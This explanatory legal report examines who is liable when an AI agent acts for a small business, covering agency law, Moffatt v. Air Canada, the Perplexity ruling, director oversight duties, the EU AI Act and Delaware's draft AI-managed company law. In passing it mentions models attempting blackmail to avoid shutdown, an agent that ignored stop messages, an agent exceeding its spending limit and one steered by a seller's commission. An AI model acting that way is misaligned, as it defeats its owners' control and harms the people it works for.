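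### An order above a private limit

The café's agent has authority to order up to $500 of stock at a time. One night it misreads a stock count and emails the cup supplier an order for twenty cases of cups printed with the café's logo, at $46 a case, for a total of $920 due in 30 days. The café pays nothing that night, so the caps on its card do not apply. The supplier has filled the agent's orders for a year, in varying sizes, and has never heard of a limit. It prints and sends the cups, and the owner refuses to pay.

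If a human assistant had placed the order, a court would look at two kinds of authority. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever the agent could reasonably understand those instructions to include. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning and picks a $150 courier over a $75 one. The assistant probably has authority to do so because the boss stressed the urgency and set no price limit. The cup order fell outside actual authority because it exceeded the café's explicit $500 limit.

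Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led the outsider to believe. The café let orders go out from its own email address and paid every invoice for a year, so the supplier had good reason to think this order was genuine. A limit that the supplier could not have known about does not change that, though a limit it knew about could. A lawyer who drafts Delaware company agreements, writing as The Innovation Attorney in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, expects courts to reach the same result for a company that acts through an AI agent.

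| What the supplier knew | Would the café probably have to pay? |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the limit, after a year of similar orders | Yes |
| The owner had written that orders above $500 need a phone call | No, unless the café keeps the cups and uses them |
| Nothing about the limit, but the order was for 2,000 cases | Perhaps not, because such an odd order should have prompted a question |

One email to each supplier therefore gives the café a defence that a limit in its own files does not.

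A human assistant who overspent might also have to repay the excess. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is authorized to spend $100 on a delivery, spends $150 and owes the principal $50. By the same reasoning, a human assistant could owe the café $420 for the cups. Software owes nothing, so the café bears the whole overspend.

Outsiders also lose a protection. When a human agent hides that they are acting for someone else, the outsider can hold the agent personally to the contract. An AI agent can't be held to a contract, so if it signs up for a service in its own name, as Naïve's agents do, the supplier has to find the firm behind it.

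### Contracts that nobody at the firm has read

Desai and Riedl doubt that agency law applies directly to software. An agency relationship requires both principal and agent to consent, and software cannot. A court can reach a similar result more simply by treating the order as the café's own act, carried out with a tool.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that most US states have adopted, takes this approach. Under West Virginia's version of the main rule, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. So the café's owner can't get out of the cup order merely by proving that everyone was asleep.

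According to the drafters' official comments, the intention to make a contract comes from programming and using the machine, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters had in mind software that follows preset instructions, but they foresaw programs that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. An agent built on a language model is much closer to these autonomous programs.

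The Act also covers some errors, but it treats those made by people and machines differently. If a customer mistakenly orders 100 sandwiches instead of 10 from the café's agent, and the agent offers no chance to check the order, the customer can cancel by promptly telling the café, returning anything received and taking no benefit from it. The café's terms cannot remove this right. If the agent writes 100 instead of 10, the café has no such right and has to rely on its contract or on the general law of mistake, which is less generous to the party that made the error.

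Two businesses can improve on this by agreeing on a procedure for catching errors. If only one follows it, that business can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. Suppose the café and its supplier agree that the supplier will phone the owner about any order above $500. The supplier then knows about the limit, and the café may be able to cancel a mistaken order if the supplier doesn't call.

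### A chatbot's promise

Courts have said little about AI agents so far. The ruling that lawyers cite most often, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a chatbot that only gave information. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew at full fare, and Air Canada refused the claim.

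Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

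The Air Canada decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so other courts need not follow it. An employee represented the airline, which gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Because the claim was for negligence, a firm that had tested its agent carefully could argue that it had taken reasonable care. However, the tribunal's remark that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website suggests that this argument might be hard to win.

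Moffatt, who won the case against Air Canada, had a screenshot of the chat. The airline relied on contract terms that it did not produce, and it offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A café with a full log of what its agent told a customer could at least check the customer's account.

### A shopping agent in the Ninth Circuit

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, set aside a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and tried to block it by technical means. When that failed, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse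 Act, the main federal law against hacking.

The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and that the court read "whoever" to mean a person. On that reading, the assistant was a tool, "however advanced", and the user had accessed Amazon's computers.

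The court attributed the agent's act to its user, which in the café's case is the café. The judges read the statute narrowly partly because they were concerned that a ruling for Amazon could expose users to criminal liability. But the case was about Perplexity's liability, not that of a customer who sends an agent to a site that forbids agents.

The ruling may also not extend to an agent with standing authority. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026) quotes the court as saying that Comet's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction. The café's agent, by contrast, starts on a schedule at 2 a.m. If it runs on a vendor's server, that server may contact the supplier's website directly, which Perplexity's servers never did. A court could then find that the vendor accessed the site.

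The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to access under this statute and left claims such as negligence open. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to divide responsibility for AI agents. Before the ruling, FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* listed who pays when an agent exceeds its authorisation as an open question, and the court did not answer it.

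Firms will often find it hard to pass a loss on to the vendor. Desai and Riedl expect agent services to come with the usual software terms, which disclaim perfect operation, and they consider it unclear how far product-liability law will help. A firm may bear the cost of the error itself. They cite a founder who built a $1.8 billion company with AI tools and honoured the wrong prices the software had quoted to customers.

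### What directors and officers still owe

Delaware law requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues note. A Delaware corporation can therefore let an agent prepare every decision but cannot appoint it to the board. By contrast, Strine (2025) writes in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that many states allow an LLC to operate without human fiduciaries, meaning people who owe it legal duties such as loyalty and care.

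Directors who delegate work still have a duty of oversight. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, by Irvin, Tucker and colleagues, traces this duty through three Delaware cases, including *Caremark* (1996) and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). In *Caremark*, the Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that gives them timely, accurate information about the company's business and legal compliance. In *Stone*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it.

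In the third case, from January 2023, shareholders alleged that a McDonald's officer responsible for workplace safety had consciously ignored warnings about sexual harassment. The Court of Chancery let the claim proceed. A chief executive or operations manager who ignores warnings about an agent could face a similar claim even without a seat on the board.

Such claims rarely succeed because a shareholder has to show bad faith, and a poor decision or a missed warning is not enough. Courts presume that directors acted in good faith, and the shareholder needs specific facts to the contrary before the case can go forward. One claim that went forward concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. The parties settled for $60 million in 2020, before any ruling on whether the directors had breached their duty.

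In a very small firm there may also be nobody to bring these claims. Shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, and a founder who owns all the shares will not sue themselves. A lawsuit becomes a real risk once the company has investors or a co-founder, or if it goes bankrupt and a trustee takes over its claims. LLC members can often reduce these duties in their operating agreement.

Suppose the café is a Delaware corporation with two outside investors, and its agent monitors the fridge. Over three months the agent sends the director 40 alerts about unsafe temperatures. The director opens all of them and does nothing, customers fall ill, and the company pays their claims. The log is evidence of what the director knew and when, which shareholders usually lack. It would prove very little if it contained only one missed alert on a busy Saturday.

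This is no reason to avoid keeping a log, because the other way to breach the duty is to have no system for monitoring a serious risk. Irvin and colleagues suggest that a court might find a breach where directors rely on a model that nobody understands for critical decisions. Such a finding seems unlikely if the firm regularly reviews the agent's acts. The test under *Caremark* is whether directors get reliable information about the business, and they can get it without knowing how the model works internally.

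### Whether the law should change

Under existing law, the person or company using an AI agent nearly always answers for its acts. Desai and Riedl want to keep it that way. They regard an agent as software and warn that legal personhood would let companies shield themselves from liability, much as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. They treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, one of which is loyalty. An agent told to buy a record player for under $450 might buy one for $350 because the shop pays the agent's maker a commission, even though another shop sells the same model for $300. A human agent who did that would breach a duty to the buyer, so they want developers to train models to avoid such conflicts and to disclose that they are acting for someone.

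They also argue that agents can't act unchecked in online commerce because a purchase needs the seller's cooperation, usually through an interface the seller controls. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is strong evidence against this, because Perplexity's Comet assistant kept shopping on Amazon through an ordinary browser even though Amazon refused to cooperate. Training agents to be loyal has a different weakness, since the company that trains the agent may also earn the commission.

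Arbel and colleagues think that holding humans responsible will not be enough once agents run for long periods with little supervision. They want the law to penalise the AI itself, which requires what they call "thick" identification, or sorting AIs into lasting units with stable goals. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Every act would carry a digital certificate that leads back to the owners. Because the AIs would stand to lose the company's assets, they would have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with AIs that had the same goals.

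This works only if models respond to the loss of assets roughly as people do. Arbel and colleagues point to experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, but those experiments are far from showing that a fine would deter them. The human owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but in other cases the victims would bear any damage that exceeded the A-corp's assets. A five-person café needs only the simpler step of tying each act to a person, which it can do with its own log.

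Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, worries more about companies that use AI and then avoid paying for the harm it causes. He would start with strict liability, so that a company whose AI injured someone would pay even if it had been careful. Later the law might allow a defence for companies with reliable evidence that their AI was safer than human judgement alone. If the company is an LLC without human fiduciaries, he would have courts trace its ownership up to human investors and managers. He would make the individual investors in the company at the top pay if that company could not.

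That last rule would be hardest on small firms. A large corporation can usually pay, so its shareholders would stay protected, but the café's owner could lose their house over an accident that careful supervision would not have prevented. The café would also struggle to use the later defence, because the model's developer holds most of the evidence about how safe it is.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that LLC law already allows a company with no human members. In his scheme, a founder forms an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws. The LLC could still own property and sign contracts. According to The Innovation Attorney, a 2023 article in *Science* similarly argued that no state's company statutes bar an AI from making an entity's decisions. However, Delaware's natural-person rule prevents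 an AI from serving as a director of a corporation.

Bayern's structure may not last long in practice. By default, many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, and it is uncertain whether courts would enforce an agreement meant to avoid this. If courts did enforce it, a victim who followed Strine's advice and traced the ownership upwards would find no owner. The structure has no obvious use for a founder who wants to be accountable.

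### Hiring and scheduling in the European Union

A café in the EU may have further duties if its agent manages people. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, attaches its main duties to uses it classes as high-risk. These include recruiting and selecting staff, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring performance. Allocating work also counts, but only where the system bases it on a person's behaviour or traits. Ordering cups is not high-risk, and asking whoever is on shift to get two quotes probably isn't either. Giving the best shifts to the employees the agent rates most punctual would be high-risk.

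For a high-risk use, the firm must assign oversight to a competent person with the necessary training and authority. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell workers before it starts using the system on them. Small firms are not exempt. A firm that installs a general-purpose agent such as OpenClaw and asks it to screen job applicants may also count as the system's provider. It would then take on much heavier duties designed for software companies, including technical documentation and risk management.

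The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. A firm should check the amended text for the date that applies to it.

Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Rejecting a job applicant would normally count as such a decision. There are exceptions, such as when the applicant explicitly consents, but the applicant can then usually ask for a person to review the decision, and can contest it. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An owner who always accepts the agent's ranking of applicants may therefore gain little legal protection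 by signing the rejections.

### What insurance might cover

Directors normally have two protections against paying claims themselves. The company promises to cover their costs if they acted in good faith, and directors' and officers' insurance pays if the company can't. Irvin and colleagues suggest amending the company's promise so that directors can rely in good faith on information that AI helped to produce. They found no standard AI exclusion in directors' and officers' policies, but expected that insurers might later exclude AI risks or cap payouts for them. They wrote shortly after the 2023 McDonald's ruling, so an owner's current policy may have different terms.

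This kind of insurance also would not cover the café's most likely losses. It protects directors against claims that they failed in their duties, but the bill for twenty cases of cups is an ordinary business debt. If the café has a crime or cyber policy, it might cover a payment to a forged bank account, provided the wording includes payments that the café's own software was authorised to make.

The owner can ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers the agent paying a fraudster, giving a customer false information, or deleting a client's data. The insurer may ask about caps, approvals and backups. The owner should answer accurately, because an insurer may refuse a claim if the café described a control it did not have.

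## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by an AI agent

Under existing law, the café pays for its agent's mistakes unless it has insurance. Officials in Delaware have proposed a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), whose legal manager would be an AI agent. The company would pay for the agent's mistakes out of its own capital, which would protect the owner. In return, the owner would have to keep the company funded, keep records of what the agent did, and accept that the state could shut the company down.

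The proposal is still a draft. In July 2025 the governor signed a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to design a test programme with the secretary of state, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). The resulting text, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and names no sponsor. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced it as of 19 November. Spotlight Delaware expects a legislator to do so in 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it creates a tax. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

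### Who could form an AIC

An AIC would have one owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. It could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and carry on any lawful business except banking. For now, AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets selected firms test something under state supervision with some rules relaxed.

The secretary of state would run the programme. A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide on applications, normally within 30 days. The committee could exempt an applicant from particular state rules, but only if the agency that enforces each rule agreed. A test could last up to 24 months, and the whole programme could last up to 30 months.

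Two definitions in section 8001 would exclude many small firms. The applicant must be an entity formed under Delaware law, and "entity" excludes individuals, so a founder without a company would have to form one first. The other party to every transaction in the test must also be an entity. An AIC could therefore buy cups from a packaging company but could not sell a coffee to a passer-by, so a shop like Andon Market would not qualify.

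If the café is a Delaware company, it could still form an AIC for wholesale trade, such as buying supplies in bulk and reselling them to hotels and other cafés. It would have to pay an application fee and an annual tax of $1,000, and put in enough capital to satisfy the state.

### A signed record of every action

Section 81-301 requires the manager to document any action it takes in a signed record, and section 81-404 requires the same of the member. These records would make it possible to distinguish human decisions from the agent's, which outsiders cannot do from the published accounts of Andon Market.

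The draft does not say what a signed record must contain. Under section 81-102, attaching an electronic symbol to a record with intent to authenticate it counts as signing. An entry such as "Bean contract cancelled, purchasing agent" might therefore comply, although it omits the trigger, the instructions and the misleading note that the café's owner needed to trace the cancellation.

The duty to keep records is broader. Under section 8010, the company running the test must keep all records of it from the ordinary course of business for at least two years after leaving the programme. Under section 8001, these records include everything the agent "receives as input or creates as output". That would cover the assistant manager's email about decaf and the supplier file as the model received it. The secretary of state could inspect these records on request.

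However, the agent's own software could produce all of them. The draft does not require an independent log, so an act the software fails to record might go unnoticed.

The penalty for poor records is also uncertain. The state could remove the company from the programme, but under section 81-303 a failure to observe formalities is not by itself a reason to make the member pay the AIC's debts. A court would have to decide whether the signed record is a formality. Members may be wary of keeping full records, since a creditor could use the log to argue that they should lose their liability protection.

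The retention period could also outlast the law. If a test ended 30 months after enactment, the company would have to keep its records until month 54, but the Act would expire in month 36. The draft has no rule for the remaining 18 months.

### What the company would be presumed to know

Some legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to prove about software. Under section 81-103, a court would presume that an AIC knows any fact its agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. The court would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

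If compaction dropped a rule from the model's input but the rule was still on file, the AIC would probably be presumed to know it. An AIC could also be presumed to know about the 1958 ban on onion contracts, which Project Vend's two agents overlooked, because a model may well have learnt about it in training. A human manager could more plausibly claim never to have heard of the ban.

Models are trained on so much material that the presumption could extend to almost any published fact, and the draft gives no test for rebutting it. The presumption also applies only to the agent and the AIC, so a creditor seeking money from the member would have to show what the member knew or should have known.

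### Ending the agent and taking over

Section 8005 requires the applicant to prove that it has enough capital, but only to swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent when the test ends, or sooner if the state ends it. The applicant must also describe its emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity. An owner could swear in good faith that the stop control works and be mistaken. Summer Yue, for example, found that her messages did not stop her agent. The committee could reduce this risk by asking for a demonstration.

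Under section 8009, the secretary of state could suspend a test immediately, or end it and order the AIC dissolved. The secretary would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company running the test had broken the law, was about to do so, or had gone beyond the AIC's purpose. Harm to the state's interests would also be enough. The company could appeal to the committee, but not to a court. Under section 81-601, a creditor or the attorney general could also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that had too little capital or was acting unlawfully.

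The state could use these powers only if it learned of a problem. The company would have to report adverse events promptly, under rules that the committee has yet to write. An order to dissolve the AIC would not stop its software, so somebody would have to shut down the program and revoke its credentials.

If the AIC loses its manager, section 81-301 requires the member to designate another agent within 30 days and to run the business in the meantime. The café's rehearsal of a day without its agent would be good preparation. But the member could not keep running the AIC itself indefinitely, because a court may dissolve an AIC that has had no agent for 30 days.

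The draft does not expressly let the member overrule an individual act by the agent. But it requires the agent to comply with the company's operating agreement, so the member could write a veto or a $500 limit into that agreement. The limit would still be only an instruction unless software or a bank enforced it.

### What a supplier would have to be told

Before dealing with another company, an AIC would have to make the disclosures in section 8008. These include who is running the test, how to contact them, when the test ends, and where to complain. The AIC would also have to disclose that its owner has some protection from liability and that Delaware does not endorse the test.

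The other company would also learn that, by going ahead, it accepts the Court of Chancery as the only court for any dispute. A packaging firm in Ohio owed $920 would therefore have to sue in Delaware, which would probably cost more than the debt.

The required disclosures leave out the AIC's capital and the limits on its agent's authority. A supplier that gives customers 30 days to pay would want to know both. Under section 81-103, outsiders count as knowing whatever is in the AIC's public filings, including the AIC's purpose. They also count as knowing what is in the operating agreement if they received a copy. An owner who sent suppliers an agreement with a $500 limit would have a better defence against a $920 order.

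### A $300,000 claim against an AIC with $80,000

Section 81-303 would make an AIC's debts its own. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted, a creditor could not collect from the member merely by arguing that the AIC was the member's agent or instrument. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that this is "like any limited liability company".

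An AIC would have to meet stricter capital rules than an ordinary LLC. It must have enough capital for its type of business and be able to keep operating and pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the secretary of state, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. The draft gives no figure for the minimum.

Even with enough capital, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" broadly enough to cover a person who should have known the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member is also liable if it allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. This gives owners a reason to describe the purpose broadly, although the description must be reasonably detailed. Section 81-302 also preserves liability under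 other law for the member's own conduct, such as carelessness in setting up the agent.

Suppose the secretary sets the minimum at $50,000, and the café company's AIC has $80,000 in cash and owes suppliers $20,000. It meets the asset test because its cash exceeds the minimum plus its debts, which total $70,000. The agent then tells a hotel company that an almond syrup contains no nuts. Guests fall ill, and the hotel company wins $300,000 from the AIC.

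The AIC now owes $320,000 and has $80,000, so it can pay 25 cents on the dollar, ignoring taxes and the cost of closing it down. The hotel gets $75,000 and is still owed $225,000.

| What a court decides | What the café company must pay | What the hotel is still owed |
|---|---|---|
| The shield holds, and the member need not add capital for this claim | Nothing more | $225,000 |
| The shield holds, but the hotel can enforce the duty to add capital | Just over $290,000 into the AIC | Nothing |
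| The AIC had too little capital when the agent answered | Up to $225,000, if the hotel also proves that the member is liable under agency law or a similar rule | Between nothing and $225,000 |
| The stated purpose covered only packaging, and the member knew the AIC was selling food | $225,000 | Nothing |

The table assumes that the café company has the money. The first two rows differ because section 81-402 requires the member to add capital "as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately capitalised. Section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. With debts of $320,000 and a minimum of $50,000, the AIC would need assets of more than $370,000. On a literal reading, the member would fund the whole claim and the shield would give it very little protection.

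A court might reject that reading, because section 81-303 also protects the member from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". It could hold that the duty to add capital covers the ordinary needs of the business but not a sudden judgment, or that the duty ends when the member dissolves the AIC. The legislature could settle the point with one sentence, and should do so before anyone relies on either reading.

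The owner's house would normally be safe in all four cases, because the member in the test must be a company. If the café company had only $60,000, the hotel could collect no more than that from it. The applicant must prove its own capital when it applies, but the draft does not require it to maintain that capital afterwards.

Insurance could cover some of the hotel's loss. The draft allows but does not require an AIC to buy it. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as arguably an entirely new challenge for insurers of directors and officers, so suitable cover may be slow to appear.

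### What the committee would have to add

The draft sets no spending limit and no approval threshold. An AIC with $80,000 could meet every capital test one day and let its agent sign a $1 million contract for coffee beans the next. The capital rules would reveal the trouble afterward but would not prevent the purchase.

The committee could fill these gaps, because it can attach conditions to an approval (section 8006), make rules (section 8004) and require more disclosures (section 8008). For the café's AIC, it could require a cap enforced by the bank, human approval of any contract worth more than $10,000 over its full term, and a copy of the log that neither the agent nor the member can edit. It could also require the AIC to tell suppliers how much capital it has.

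An approval requirement might conflict with the draft's definition of an AI agent, which is software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". Approving a few unusual contracts a month is probably not routine supervision. But if a person had to approve every order, the software might no longer count as an agent, and the AIC would have no lawful manager.

A change of model could also weaken the committee's checks. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, but the member can change these without amending the agreement as long as the summary stays correct. Unless the committee required notice of such changes, an AIC approved on one model's record could later run on another model.

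### The case for a separate legal form

John Nay, the founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, give the fullest defence of the draft law in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that a ban on companies run by agents is unlikely to work. They would rather give such companies a recognised legal identity, so that courts can award damages against a defined entity and officials can trace what the agent did. They expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure if these companies have no supervised way to operate in the United States.

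Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee that worked on the proposal, told a June meeting that Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock-trading platforms and that no clear party is accountable when agents' transactions go wrong, according to Spotlight Delaware. Morgan Stanley is a weak example because anyone harmed by its agents would know whom to sue. Agents with no known owner are a better example, but whoever runs them is unlikely to apply to a state committee and disclose past convictions and lawsuits.

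The programme would therefore mostly attract companies that courts can already find. Legislators could still learn from it how such companies fail and how much capital they need, but they would learn less about the anonymous operators that the programme's supporters worry about.

Legal certainty is a stronger argument for the draft law. Nay co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article that found no clear bar to an agent operating a company. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez has told the AI Commission that an agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Both could be right, since starting a company is different from operating one. But a business that wants an agent as its legal manager would benefit from a statute that clearly allows it.

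Outsiders would find an AIC's acts harder to trace than those of the "A-corp" that Arbel and colleagues propose, which would attach a certificate to each act. An AIC would have to identify the company behind it before dealing with someone, but it could keep the signed record of each act in its own files.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who wrote the defence, both have an interest in the proposal. Their article describes Nay's company, Norm Ai, as leading the public-private partnership developing the framework, and Norm Ai reposted the article as an announcement of that partnership. Norm Ai could gain customers if the form succeeds. As secretary of state, Patibanda-Sanchez would review applications, chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital.

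The state has a financial interest too. Taxes and fees on companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". During the test, even 1,000 AICs would pay only $1 million in annual tax, so the benefit depends on the legislature making the form permanent.

### Objections to the shield and to secrecy

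On 26 October 2026 James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The governor's office was reviewing the letter.

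Comer's main objection is that the AIC would help owners escape responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by their agents. The draft partly answers this, since the company running the test stays subject to Delaware's criminal and consumer-protection laws, and section 8003 gives it no immunity from civil damages for its own acts. But if the hotel's loss came from an honest error by a well-funded AIC, the owner might pay nothing beyond the capital already in it. An owner who uses an ordinary LLC can get similar protection today, so the objection applies to limited liability in general as well as to the AIC.

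*Pas d'humain aux commandes* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a machine-written summary of an Ars Technica report, reports that Comer also fears companies are using state AI initiatives to shape regulation against their competitors. Norm Ai's role makes this concern reasonable, but it does not show that the company wrote any rule in its own favour. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the programme, though the documents Comer requested might show this.

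Legal scholars have criticised the shield for opposite reasons. TechSpot reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that it seemed too generous and lacked a developed justification. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, on the Business Law Prof Blog, questioned whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection at all. The hotel example supports both concerns, because the member could owe nothing or the whole claim depending on how a court reads the duty to add capital.

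Critics also object to the programme's secrecy. Quinn reports that the draft would exempt many records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Under section 8011, anything a company submits to the programme would be exempt, including its periodic reports. Officials could share complaints and investigation results with other agencies, but the public would normally have no right to see them. A supplier could not find out from the state whether earlier suppliers had complained about an AIC.

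Some secrecy is defensible because an application may contain trade secrets and details of security measures, and firms might not apply, or might report fewer problems, if competitors could read everything. With a narrower exemption, the law could protect that material and still require the state to publish the number of complaints and adverse events, the exemptions it granted and the reasons for each suspension.

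The committee would have to publish a final report, but interim reports would be optional. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect the programme to leave legislators "a full record" for deciding what to do next. If the state took the full six months allowed to start the programme, and a test ran until the programme closed, the final report would not be due until 42 months after enactment, six months after the Act had expired.
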